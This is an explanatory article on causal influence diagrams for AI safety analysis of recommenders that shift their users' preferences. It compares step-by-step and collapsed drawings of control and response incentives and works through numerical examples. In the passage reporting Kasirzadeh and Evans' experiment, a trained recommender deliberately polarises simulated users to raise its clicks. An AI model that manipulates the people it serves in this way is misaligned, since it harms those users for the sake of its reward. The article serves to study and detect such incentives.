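# Step-by-step and collapsed influence diagrams for AI systems that change their users' preferences

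## How influence diagrams show what an agent would control and respond to

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the quantities that define its success, and other relevant variables. Its arrows run from causes to effects. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out, without examining a system's internals, which parts of its surroundings it could gain by influencing and which its choices would have to respond to.

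Recommender systems and AI assistants raise both questions. A recommender learns what a user likes and picks posts to match, and the posts may in turn change what the user likes. This repeats over many rounds. In each round, the system observes, acts and receives a score, and the user's preferences may shift. One common-sense way to draw this is a step-by-step diagram, which has separate preference, decision and reward nodes for every round. Another is a collapsed diagram, which merges the preferences of all rounds into one node. The collapsed diagram is much easier to read, but analyzing the merged node can give a different result from analyzing the nodes it replaces. No published work appears to compare the two drawings systematically, so much of the comparison has to rely on criteria that researchers proved for simpler diagrams. A recommender that shows one post to one user is enough to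 introduce these criteria.

### The parts of a diagram

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph with three types of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes hold the numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximise, and all other nodes are chance nodes. No arrow leaves a utility node. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows forward, and "acyclic" means that no directed path leads from a node back to itself.

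The one-post recommender needs six nodes:

- opinion before: the user's political opinion on arrival (chance);
- viewing history: what the user watched in the past, which depends on the opinion before (chance);
- account number: an arbitrary label that depends on nothing (chance);
- post: political or neutral, which the recommender picks after seeing the viewing history and the account number (decision);
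- opinion after: the user's opinion once the post has had its effect, which depends on the opinion before and on the post (chance);
- click: whether the user clicks, which depends on the post and on the opinion after (utility).

An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The values the agent sees make up its decision context.

The diagram has two opinion nodes because a single one would create a cycle, with arrows running from opinion to viewing history to post and back to opinion. Influence diagrams must be acyclic, so a diagram with one opinion node has to leave out either the effect of opinion on the post or the effect of the post on opinion.

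The diagram has arrows but no numbers. A full model adds, for each node except the decision, a function that computes the node's value from its parents and its own noise term. It also adds probabilities for the noise. Carey and colleagues call this a structural causal influence model. The decision node has no function until someone supplies a policy, a rule that maps each decision context to a choice, possibly at random. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total utility.

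### Control incentives

An agent has a control incentive on a variable when it can change its utility through its decision's effect on that variable. A post affects whether the user clicks both directly, because some posts are more clickable than others, and through its effect on the user's opinion. To identify a control incentive on the user's opinion, the definition has to isolate the second route.

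Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain control incentives using two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. The variable has a control incentive if the first copy affects utility.

In a made-up example, a political post would make a calm user heated, and a neutral post would leave the user calm. Heated users click on political posts 60% of the time, while calm users click on political posts 40% of the time and on neutral posts 30% of the time. The optimal policy therefore shows the political post and gets a 60% click rate. If the copy that acts through opinion is set to "neutral" and the other copy stays at "political", the user sees a political post but stays calm, as if the post had been neutral, and clicks 40% of the time. The 20-percentage-point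 difference is the part of the click rate that came from changing the user's opinion.

The 40% figure is the expected value of a nested counterfactual: the utility that would result if one variable behaved as under another decision and all else followed the actual one. Write $X_d$ for the value that variable $X$ would take under decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ for the utility when $X$ takes that value while the agent's actual decision stands. The noise terms keep their values throughout, so both halves of the comparison concern the same user. Carey and colleagues then define a control incentive on $X$ as follows: for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is a decision context $pa_D$, with probability above zero, and an alternative decision $d$ such that

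$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

The formula must hold for every optimal policy, so a single exception removes the control incentive. For example, if the recommender could also show a cat video that draws clicks 60% of the time whatever the user's opinion, always showing that video would also be optimal. Swapping the opinion would not change that policy's clicks, so the opinion would no longer have a control incentive. The sign "≠" covers losses as well as gains, which makes the word "incentive" slightly misleading when the change is a loss. If heated users clicked on political posts only 50% of the time and calm users 60%, the political post would still draw more clicks than the neutral one, and the opinion would still have a control incentive, even though the change of opinion now reduces the recommender's clicks.

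The wording of the definition has changed since 2020. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), which extends a 2021 conference version of the work, uses the longer name "instrumental control incentive". Its definition is stricter because the inequality must hold in the same decision context for every optimal policy. The graphical test is the same under both definitions.

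A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node (or ending at $X$, if $X$ is itself the utility). The path is necessary because the two sides of the formula are equal without it. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ for every $d$, and if none leads from $X$ to a utility, then changing $X$ doesn't change the utility. To show that the path is also sufficient, Carey and colleagues take any diagram that has one and build a model on it. Each node on the path copies the value of the node before it, and every other node is always 0. The agent's best choice is 1, which makes the utility 1. If $X$ had instead taken the value it has under the choice 0, the utility would have been 0.

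In the recommender's diagram, the click and the user's opinion after the post pass the test, but the opinion before the post fails it. A recommender might well do better with users whose opinions were already heated, but the post can't change the opinion they held before seeing it. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction with a gardener who would like to control the weather but has only a sprinkler. Older work on the value of control counts the weather, because the only requirement there is that control would be useful if the agent had it.

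An agent can influence a variable even when it has no control incentive on it. If the example's numbers changed so that political posts drew clicks 60% of the time from both calm and heated users, the recommender would still show the political post and the user would still end up heated. But the recommender would gain no clicks by changing the user's opinion, so there would be no control incentive on that opinion. Carey introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, to cover such side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines a third concept, intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, but proves the same path condition for it as for control incentives.

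### Response incentives

A response incentive exists on a variable $X$ when every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy there is a value $x$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise terms with $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$, where $D_x$ is the decision the policy produces when $X$ is set to $x$. The agent chooses its policy before the intervention, so it cannot adjust the policy in response. For example, a recommender has a response incentive on the user's viewing history if every optimal policy would show a different post after some change to that history.

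The answer is yes only if the variable affects something the agent sees and that observation is worth using. The second requirement depends on whether information can travel between two nodes, given what the agent already knows. Unlike causal influence, information can travel against the arrows. Rain wets a lawn, so a wet lawn is evidence of rain. The test for whether information can travel is d-separation, which checks each inner node on every path between the two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Each inner node fits one of three patterns.

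- In a chain, such as opinion before → opinion after → click, information passes unless the middle node is among the known variables.
- In a fork, such as viewing history ← opinion before → opinion after, information also passes unless the middle node is known. The history is evidence about the later opinion because both have the earlier opinion as a cause.
- In a collider, such as opinion before → opinion after ← post, the rule flips. No information passes unless the middle node, or something downstream of it, is known. Take users who saw a post picked at random. Among those who ended up heated, the ones who saw a neutral post are more likely to have arrived heated.

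A single closed inner node blocks a path. A set of known variables d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them, and the nodes are then independent, given those variables, in every model with that graph. If any path stays open, the nodes are dependent in at least one such model and, according to Carey, in almost all of them.

With this in hand, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if, for some observation $W$ and some utility $U$:

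1. a directed path leads from $X$ to $W$ (which may be $X$ itself);
2. a directed path leads from the decision to $U$;
3. $W$ and $U$ are not d-separated given the decision and the other observations.

The third condition requires that the observation still carry information about the utility once the decision and everything else the agent sees are taken into account. The viewing history meets this condition in the recommender's diagram. The recommender observes neither the user's opinion before the post nor the opinion after it, so the path from the history back to the earlier opinion, forward to the later opinion and on to the click is open. The earlier opinion has a directed path to the history, so it also admits a response incentive.

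The account number fails the test because both of its routes to the click are closed. The first is a chain through the post, which is known, so it is closed. The second runs from the account number to the post, then backwards to the viewing history and on to the click. The post is a collider on this route, so knowing it opens the route at that point, but the recommender also knows the viewing history, which blocks the route there. An optimal recommender can therefore ignore account numbers.

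Response incentives also depend on what else the agent sees. If the recommender could read the user's opinion directly, the viewing history would add nothing and would lose its response incentive. Carey gives a quicker way to apply the same test, which is to delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that adds nothing, then check whether a directed path still leads from $X$ to the decision.

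| Variable | Control incentive possible? | Response incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion before | No, the post cannot affect it | Yes, through the viewing history |
| Viewing history | No, the post cannot affect it | Yes |
| Account number | No, the post cannot affect it | No, it adds no useful information |
| Opinion after | Yes | No, it comes after the choice |
| Click | Yes | No, it comes after the choice |

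The two incentives land on different opinion nodes. This is the feature of the diagram that is most at risk when someone merges them.

### Possible incentives and actual ones

The table lists incentives as "possible" because a graph cannot establish more than that. If the required path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive. If the path is present, some model with that graph has it, but the model used in the proof is very artificial, with values copied along a line of nodes and everything else switched off. A particular recommender may have an arrow from opinion to click in its diagram and still gain no reward through it, as with the cat video above. Finding no path is therefore much stronger evidence against an incentive than finding one is for it, provided that the arrows are right.

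The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the analysis can distinguish some response from none but not an appropriate response from a bad one. Carey and colleagues warn that if one variable closely tracks another, a control incentive on the second may lead to the same behaviour as a control incentive on the first. Finding no control incentive on the first variable then provides little reassurance.

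Whether a control incentive appears also depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. Carey's example is a system that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. In one diagram, the action affects a later state, the later state affects the reward, and the reward is the utility. The later state lies on a path from decision to utility, so it admits a control incentive. In another diagram, the utility is the estimate itself, which depends only on the present state and the action. The later state no longer leads to any utility, so the control incentive disappears, even though the physical system is the same. Carey concedes that harmful influence on the later state could still be finely tuned to the system's objective. The result changes here because the modeller moved the utility node, and results that depend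 on merging or splitting preference nodes deserve the same suspicion.

### Diagrams with more than one decision

Carey and colleagues proved both criteria for a single decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that work on incentives had not gone beyond one agent and one decision. A recommender that shows a second post makes a second decision, so it falls outside these proofs. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways the single-decision analysis sometimes extends to multiple decisions.

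One way to apply the criteria to a diagram with several decisions is to pick one decision and assume that the others follow fixed policies, so that they behave like chance nodes. For example, a recommender might show two posts, with a click after each. For the first post, control incentives are possible on the user's opinion after either post, because the first post can affect both opinions and both can affect clicks. The second post can affect only the later opinion, so a control incentive is possible only on that one.

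*MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents with short-sighted objectives, uses its diagrams this way, one action at a time. Its theorem compares two agents at a given action. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise reward over a whole episode, has a control incentive on the state that the action produces and on all later states and rewards. An agent trained with the paper's method has a control incentive on the state that the action produces and on the action's two rewards, an immediate reward and an approval score, but on nothing later.

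Everitt and colleagues object that policies do adapt. A control incentive concerns a hypothetical change to the environment that gives the agent a separate way to control one variable, and there is little reason to expect every other policy to stay the same after that change. They exempt response incentives, which concern interventions made after the policies are in place. Their example is an actor-critic system, which resembles Carey's Q-learner but treats the estimate as a second agent. The actor chooses actions to get a good score from the critic, which tries to predict the real reward. With the critic held fixed, no path runs from the action through the state to the actor's score, so there is no control incentive on the state under the single-decision test. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state and collect more reward, because the critic's scores follow the reward.

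The other way is to draw a policy-node diagram, which treats the whole policy as one decision that sets the rules for all rounds at once. The agent then has no other decisions to account for, but Everitt and colleagues name two drawbacks. The method works only when there is a single agent, and it doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to. In the example with two posts, the policy node has a path through both opinions to the clicks, so both opinions admit a control incentive, but the graph doesn't show that the second post cannot influence the first opinion.

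Collapsing the agent's decisions into a single policy node also removes every response incentive from the diagram, a drawback that Everitt and colleagues do not list. The response criterion requires an observation, but an agent normally picks its policy before it observes anything, so the policy node has none. The recommender still reacts to each user's history, but that reaction is now part of the policy it selects. The lack of response incentives in the diagram is therefore a result of how it was drawn, and is little evidence that the recommender has no incentive to respond to its users.

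General results for diagrams with several decisions are still incomplete. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) establishes when an observation can be useful in a broad class of diagrams, but leaves control and response incentives to future work. Carey has since proposed multi-decision definitions of both. As a rule of thumb, Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision test when no other mechanism adapts to the intervention in question. A recommender meets that condition if its later posts come from a frozen policy, but may not if the operator retrains the policy on the clicks that earlier posts produced.

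## A click-maximising recommender drawn with one preference node and drawn round by round

Carey and colleagues apply their criteria to a social media algorithm that resembles the one-post recommender, except that it picks many posts and maximises clicks over a period. Its diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the algorithm reads before it chooses the posts. The posts and the original opinions shape the user's influenced opinions, and the clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

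The two opinion nodes get the same verdicts as in the one-post example: the original opinions admit a response incentive and the influenced opinions admit a control incentive. Carey and colleagues suggest how an algorithm might gain by changing opinions: if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, it could get more clicks by making users more emotional. (They also propose a different objective that would remove the control incentive.)

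This simple diagram already merges many rounds. Suppose a user scrolls through fifty posts in an evening, and each post might shift their opinions a little. The diagram has one node for all fifty posts, one for the total clicks, and two preference nodes, one for the user's opinions before the system acts and one for their opinions afterwards. No arrow leads from the second preference node to the posts, so the algorithm in the diagram cannot react to an opinion it has changed. A real feed can pick the thirtieth post after seeing how the user reacted to the first twenty-nine.

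### Collapsing the opinions into one node

Someone who wants an even simpler picture might merge the two opinion nodes as well. The collapsed diagram then has three nodes: the user's preferences $P$, the posts and the clicks. It needs four arrows:

- $P$ → posts, because the recommender adapts to the user;
- posts → $P$, because the posts change the user;
- $P$ → clicks and posts → clicks, because both affect whether the user clicks.

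The first two arrows form a cycle, so this drawing isn't a causal influence diagram. Cycles aren't allowed because computing each variable from its parents requires an order in which parents come before children. In a cycle no such order exists, and the equations may have several solutions or none.

A simple example can produce both failures. Suppose that political posts always leave a user heated and neutral posts always leave a user calm. If the recommender shows political posts to heated users and neutral posts to calm ones, the equations have two solutions. The user could be heated and see political posts, or be calm and see neutral ones, and nothing in the model determines which. If the recommender does the opposite, the equations have no solution, because a heated user sees neutral posts and must therefore be calm, while a calm user sees political posts and must therefore be heated.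 A real user with this recommender, though, would arrive calm, see a political post, become heated and see a neutral post next. The contradiction appears only because $P$ has to represent the user's preferences at two different times.

To keep a single preference node, the modeller has to delete one of the two arrows in the cycle.

Deleting the arrow from posts to $P$ gives a fixed-user diagram, in which the recommender observes preferences it cannot change. $P$ admits a response incentive, because the recommender observes it and it affects clicks, but no control incentive, because no path leads from the posts to $P$.

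Many real algorithms assume that users' preferences are fixed. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, give two examples. Matrix factorisation fills the gaps in a table of users' ratings and treats those ratings as permanent. A contextual bandit, which learns from the feedback on each recommendation, predicts that feedback from a fixed list of numbers describing the user's tastes. The researchers model a bandit of this kind whose users' preferences shift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the bandit still learns the population's preferences even though its model of the users is wrong. But bandits that rely more on what they have learned and try fewer other items can polarise their users.

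The fixed-user diagram therefore represents such a bandit's assumption that users don't change, and omits its effects on them. Whether "no control incentive" is correct depends on how the system chooses its posts. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that an incentive analysis applies to the model in which the agent is optimal. An agent that picks the best posts for users it treats as fixed has no incentive to change them, even if it changes them by accident. A reinforcement learning agent trained on whole sessions can have that incentive, because its reward includes any extra clicks that come from changing users. For that agent, the fixed-user diagram would wrongly show no control incentive, whatever the designers believed about their users.

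Deleting $P$ → posts instead gives a blind diagram, in which the recommender changes preferences that it cannot see. $P$ now admits a control incentive, because it lies on a path from the posts to the clicks, but no longer admits a response incentive, because it has no path to the posts. A newspaper editor who chooses a front page without knowing anything about its readers is in roughly this position. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain nested counterfactuals using a diagram of this form, with political or apolitical posts, one opinion node and clicks. The diagram suits that purpose but would be a poor model of a personalised feed, which is meant to respond to the user.

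Both of these diagrams are wrong because they leave out an arrow. Deleting an arrow can break a directed path but can't create one, so if the blind diagram shows a control incentive on $P$, the real system also has the path behind it. The "no" verdicts are unreliable because each follows directly from the deletion.

### Drawing three rounds

A step-by-step diagram avoids the cycle without deleting either effect. It gives the user's preferences a new node in each round. For three rounds, $t = 1, 2, 3$, the nodes are the preferences $P_t$, a signal of those preferences $O_t$, the post $A_t$ and the clicks $C_t$. The arrows are:

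- $P_t \to O_t \to A_t$: the recommender sees a signal of the user's current preferences and then picks a post;
- $A_t \to C_t$ and $P_t \to C_t$: clicks depend on the post and on the preferences the user had when the post appeared;
- $A_t \to P_{t+1}$ and $P_t \to P_{t+1}$: the next preferences depend on the post and on the current preferences.

Each $C_t$ is a utility node, and the recommender maximises $C_1 + C_2 + C_3$. The user and the recommender still influence each other, but every arrow now stays within its round or leads to the next one, so no path returns to its starting point.

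The published criteria apply to a single decision, so the first three rows of the table cover one post at a time, with the rules for the other two held fixed. Farquhar and colleagues do much the same for a similar recommender. The fourth row covers the policy-node diagram.

| Decision | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post, $A_1$ | Response | Control | Control |
| Second post, $A_2$ | Response | Response | Control |
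| Third post, $A_3$ | Response | Response | Response |
| Policy for all three posts | Neither | Control | Control |

As before, these are possible incentives, not actual ones.

The first post can change $P_2$, which affects the clicks in round 2. $P_2$ also carries over into $P_3$, which affects the clicks in round 3, so both $P_2$ and $P_3$ admit a control incentive. Changing $P_2$ can also affect clicks through the recommender's later choices, because it changes the signal $O_2$, which can change the second post. The recommender could gain by making the user easier to please or by making the user's preferences easier for its later policy to infer.

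The second post comes too late to change $P_2$, but it can depend on $P_2$ through $O_2$. It can also depend on $P_1$, even if the recommender has no memory, because a change to the user's initial preferences would carry forward to $P_2$ and then $O_2$, and could alter the second post. Giving the recommender a memory of earlier signals and posts leaves the table unchanged. The current signal would still add information about the current preferences, which the recommender never sees directly, and no post would gain a path to an earlier preference.

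The third post has no control incentive on any preference, but it may still change the user. The diagram could include a fourth preference node, $P_4$, for the user's state after the session, with an arrow from $A_3$. The third post would have no control incentive on $P_4$, because $P_4$ would not affect any clicks. This result depends on where the modeller ends the period. If the modeller adds a fourth round of clicks, the third post has a control incentive on $P_4$. A diagram that covers only today's session will therefore omit part of the incentive if the operator trains its recommender to bring users back tomorrow.

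The pattern extends to any number of rounds. Post $A_t$ admits a response incentive on $P_s$ when $s \le t$, and a control incentive when $s > t$. The incentive on a preference from the middle of the session therefore changes from control to response as the session goes on. For example, the first post admits a control incentive on $P_2$, while the second and third posts admit response incentives on it.

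The policy-node row looks like the first row, except that the response incentive has disappeared, because a policy node observes nothing.

The simpler diagrams each give part of this table. The before-and-after diagram gives the verdicts in the first row, with a response incentive on the earliest preferences and a control incentive on everything later. The fixed-user diagram gives the verdicts in the third row. The blind diagram gives the policy node's verdicts for $P_2$ and $P_3$. Two analysts could therefore draw the same recommender with a single preference node and reach opposite conclusions, each correct for some decision but not for the recommender as a whole.

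The table also shows why the published before-and-after diagram has no arrow from the later preferences to the posts. Merging $P_2$ and $P_3$ while leaving the posts separate would create a cycle, since $P_2$ affects the second post and the second post affects $P_3$. Merging the posts too would still leave a cycle unless the modeller dropped that arrow. One could also read the "posts" node as the choice of a rule for the whole session, made after the algorithm has looked at its model of the user. The algorithm's later reactions would then be part of the rule. The formalism allows this reading, since Everitt and colleagues say in *Agent Incentives* that single-decision diagrams can represent the choice of a policy, but they describe the example as a choice of posts.

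### Why one node cannot carry both incentives

No cell in the table contains both incentives. This is true of every causal influence diagram, and the proof uses only the path conditions from the two published criteria.

Take any decision $D$ and any other variable $X$. If $X$ has a control incentive for $D$, a directed path leads from $D$ to $X$. If $X$ has a response incentive for $D$, a directed path leads from $X$ to one of the decision's observations, and from there to $D$. Put the two together:

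$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to D.$$

This is a cycle, which an influence diagram by definition cannot contain, so no variable can have both incentives for the same decision. This is true whatever the numbers are, because an actual incentive requires the path just as a possible one does. If a diagram has several decisions, the result applies to each one when the analyst fixes the rules for the others, because the full graph still has no cycles.

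The proof does not use utility, so it establishes the broader result that no variable can both affect a decision and be affected by it. This result follows from time order and does not show how well the recommender's goals fit the user's.

People often say that a recommender adapts to its users and also shapes them. That sounds like a claim about one thing, the user's preferences, with influence running in both directions. A causal influence diagram can represent the claim in either of two ways:

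1. With one decision and two preference nodes, the decision responds to the earlier preferences and controls the later ones. The before-and-after diagram does this.
2. With two decisions and one preference node, the first decision controls the preferences and the second responds to them. For example, a recommender might show a new user a post without knowing anything about them, observe the preferences that result and use them to pick another post.

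An influence diagram with one decision node and one preference node cannot show that a recommender both responds to preferences and changes them, because the two arrows would form a cycle. When a collapsed diagram of an adaptive recommender shows no control incentive on preferences, the first thing to check is whether the modeller had to delete an arrow to make the diagram acyclic.

The result does not extend to the older notion of value of control, which doesn't require a path from the decision to the node. *Agent Incentives* shows that every node in the published recommender diagram except the decision admits positive value of control. The original opinions therefore admit both positive value of control and a response incentive, although the diagram has no cycle.

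A set of variables can also have both incentives. The first post responds to one member of the set $\{P_1, P_2, P_3\}$ and can control the other two. An analyst can therefore ask about "the user's preferences" in general without merging nodes, by checking whether at least one node in the set has the incentive. Merging the set into one node that stores all three values would bring the cycle back.

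### How other step-by-step diagrams differ

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call user tampering learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the nodes that represent the user's interests at different times. An instrumental goal requires that a particular change to the node would raise the expected reward, so it is a stronger condition than a path in the graph.

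Kasirzadeh and Evans build their diagram by adding nodes to a simpler one, which has nodes only for recommendations, rewards and a state that records how the user reacted to recent recommendations. They give the example of two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To explain the difference, the diagram needs a node for the user's interests, which the recommender doesn't observe. Adding one for each time step creates a path from a recommendation to the user's later interests, then to a later state and finally to a reward. An analyst could not have found this control incentive in the simpler diagram, because it had no node for interests.

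Their diagram also differs from the three-round one in its timing. The recommender sees a record of past reactions, with no fresh signal of what the user currently likes. The user's interests in one round affect the state in the next round, so they cannot influence a recommendation until then, and that recommendation can affect only the interests of the round after it. Under the same criteria, the diagram admits a response incentive for a recommendation in round $t$ on interests from round $t-1$ and earlier, and a control incentive on interests from round $t+1$ onwards, as long as rewards follow. Interests in round $t$ have neither incentive, because the recommender can no longer change them and has not yet learned about them. In the three-round table, switching from fresh signals to past clicks would change the cells on the diagonal from "response" to "neither".

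Kasirzadeh and Evans then used Q-learning to train a recommender on five types of simulated user, to see whether it would use the path. In each session the recommender made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They built in a polarisation effect, so that users shown articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own.

With left-wing users, the learned policy spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles to find out what they liked. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and later exploited the resulting polarisation. The policy used preference tampering on every type of user except centrists. This behaviour combines both incentives, because the recommender responds to the user's early interests to choose how to change the later ones.

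The simulation also shows why time matters. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article to polarise them initially loses the recommender 0.3 expected clicks. Click probabilities are capped at 75%, so polarisation could add at most 0.35 expected clicks to each later left-wing article. Showing the right-wing article therefore increases total expected clicks only if enough recommendations remain, and it can never do so on the last one.

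The experiment is good evidence that a standard learning algorithm can find and use such a path when doing so increases its reward. It is much weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers built that rewarding path into the experiment and describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified.

Kasirzadeh and Evans decide whether a policy exploits tampering by comparing it with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The fixed-user diagram shows this hypothetical case, so it is a useful benchmark for a recommender even when it would be misleading as a description of how the recommender works.

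Farquhar and colleagues divide the user differently. Their general diagram has two state nodes at each step. One holds "delicate" state, the parts of the world that are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation and hard to specify a good reward for, and the other holds everything else. In their recommender example, users' preferences are delicate, but their loyalty to the platform is not. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and the researchers regard building loyalty through good service as legitimate.

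Merging preferences and loyalty into a single "user state" node would hide this distinction, even in a diagram with separate rounds. The merged node would have a control incentive as soon as loyalty affected future clicks, whether the recommender served its users well or manipulated them. Separate nodes also show an indirect route in the general diagram, where actions can affect the non-delicate state, which can then affect the delicate state one step later. Deleting only the direct arrows from posts to preferences would leave this route open, so Farquhar and colleagues' proof for their method removes both sets of arrows.

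### A causal graph without changing preferences

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) represents many rounds of recommendation without a node for changing preferences. Each user has a fixed set of initial preferences. The recommendation in each round depends on the user's history and on other users' data. The user's feedback depends on the recommendation, the initial preferences, the history and possibly the other users' data. The recommendation and feedback then become part of the history for the next round.

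This is a causal graph with no decision or utility nodes. Sharma and colleagues use it to measure how much power users have over what they see. One of their measures, reachability, is the highest probability of a particular recommendation that a user could achieve by changing their own ratings. Reachability shows how strongly a system responds to its user, which an incentive diagram cannot show. In tests on about a million film ratings, users had more of this power over a matrix factorisation system than over a recurrent neural network.

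To compare the graph with the three-round diagram, one can treat each recommendation as a decision and add a utility node that copies the feedback from each round. The feedback itself cannot be a utility node because it has an arrow to the later history. No arrow leads into the initial preferences, so no recommendation can have a control incentive on them. From the second round onwards, however, the initial preferences admit a response incentive because they affect earlier feedback, which the recommender receives in the history. An analyst who looked only at the node labelled "preference" would reach the same conclusions as with the fixed-user diagram.

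But Sharma and colleagues allow recommendations to change users through the history, since what a user has already seen and rated can affect how they rate the next item. The history in round 2 admits a control incentive for the first recommendation and a response incentive for the second, just as $P_2$ does in the three-round table.

A control incentive on the history is harder to interpret than one on $P_2$. A recommender could gain from a particular history because that history changed the user, or because it provided information that improves later recommendations. The second reason applies even if the user never changes. In Sharma and colleagues' basic example, each rating depends only on the item and the user's fixed initial preferences. A recommender might still suggest an unfamiliar film to find out whether the user likes its genre, and the history would still admit a control incentive.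 A control incentive on the history is therefore poor evidence of an incentive to manipulate.

A modeller can separate the two reasons by adding a node for the user's current preferences in each round, calculated from the initial preferences and the history. History then affects feedback through current preferences, while its arrow to the next recommendation remains separate. This is enough if the history records everything that changes the user. If friends, news or a change of job also affect the user's preferences, the new nodes need their own noise terms. Past ratings then partly reflect what the user had already come to like, and without the preference nodes an analyst could mistake this for an effect of the ratings on the user.

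## A five-post session worked out in numbers

The three-round table shows which incentives the graph allows. Numbers are needed to find out which of them a recommender actually has and how many clicks are at stake. Koen Holtman gives a numerical example in a comment on *counterfactual control incentives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post criticises the alternative objective that Carey and colleagues proposed. Holtman uses his example to test that objective, but the example is just as useful for a recommender that maximises clicks.

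Holtman's recommender chooses five posts, which it suggests to the user in turn. The user either clicks on each suggestion or leaves the site, which ends the session. The chance of a click depends on the subject:

- a cat post gets a click 50% of the time;
- a panda post gets a click 40% of the time from a user who has not yet clicked on one;
- a panda post always gets a click from a user who has, because that first click changes the user's opinion of pandas.

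Holtman concludes that panda posts maximise clicks, but he gives no expected totals. The totals below follow from his three probabilities and two assumptions about points he leaves open: users who become panda fans still click on cat posts 50% of the time, and clicking on a cat post changes nobody's opinion. The shorter sessions and the variations in the information available to the recommender are also additions to his example.

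### Why the best choice depends on the length of the session

A user who sees only cat posts clicks on the first with probability 1/2, gets as far as clicking on the second with probability 1/4, and so on. Over $n$ posts, the expected number of clicks is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots + \frac{1}{2^n} = 1 - \frac{1}{2^n}.$$

Showing cats gets fewer than one click on average, however long the session. With pandas, 60% of users leave at the first post and the other 40% click on every post, so the expected number of clicks over $n$ posts is $0.4n$.

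| Posts in the session | Only cats | Only pandas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.0 |

The best choice changes when the session goes from one post to two. Allowing sequences that mix cats and pandas doesn't change this. With two posts, a cat followed by a panda brings 0.7 clicks, and a panda followed by a cat brings 0.6. With five posts, the best mixed sequence is four pandas followed by a cat, which brings 1.8.

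Starting with a panda instead of a cat lowers the recommender's expected clicks on the first post by 0.1. In a two-post session, it raises expected clicks on the second post by 0.15, because 40% of users click on a second panda and only 25% click on a second cat. In a one-post session, it gains nothing, because no later click depends on the user's opinion, as with the last post in the three-round diagram.

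The longer the session, the more clicks the recommender can give up on the first post and still get more overall. With five posts, pandas would get more expected clicks than cats (1.0 compared with 0.97) even if only 20% of users clicked on the first one. The averages don't show that, under Holtman's probabilities, the click-maximising recommender drives away 60% of its users before they click on anything, compared with 50% for cats. Clicks from the users it converts make up for this loss.

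The length of the session can also determine whether the recommender needs information about its users' preferences. Suppose that half of all users arrive as panda fans, and that the recommender can identify them. If it has only one post, it should show pandas to the fans and cats to everyone else, so every optimal policy responds to the user's original opinion. If it has two posts, it should show pandas to everyone, because it gains more by trying to convert the other users than by adapting to them. It can then ignore the original opinion. The response incentive on the original opinion therefore disappears at the same session length at which the control incentive on the later opinion appears.

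### How many clicks the change of opinion is worth

The control incentive is easiest to calculate in the two-post session, with every user starting unconverted. The three-round diagram needs one change. It made each click a utility node, but in Holtman's example a click can change the user's opinion and keeps the session going, so each click becomes a chance node, and a utility node copies it.

The first post now affects the second click both through the user's opinion after the first post, $P_2$, and through whether the user is still there. The control incentive on $P_2$ concerns only the effect through opinion.

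Two pandas bring 0.8 clicks. The nested counterfactual keeps the first panda post and the clicks it gets, but gives the user the opinion that a cat post would have left. 40% of users still click on the first post, but they reach the second one unconverted. What they do next depends on what the second post is:

- If the second post is a panda whatever the user's opinion, 40% of these users click on it, and the expected total is $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.56$.
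- If the recommender reads the user's opinion and switches to cats for anyone who isn't a fan, 50% of them click, and the total is $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

Both totals differ from 0.8, so there is a control incentive in either case. The change of opinion is worth 0.24 clicks to a recommender that cannot react and 0.2 to one that can. It is worth less to the second, which can choose later posts to suit users whose opinions it failed to change.

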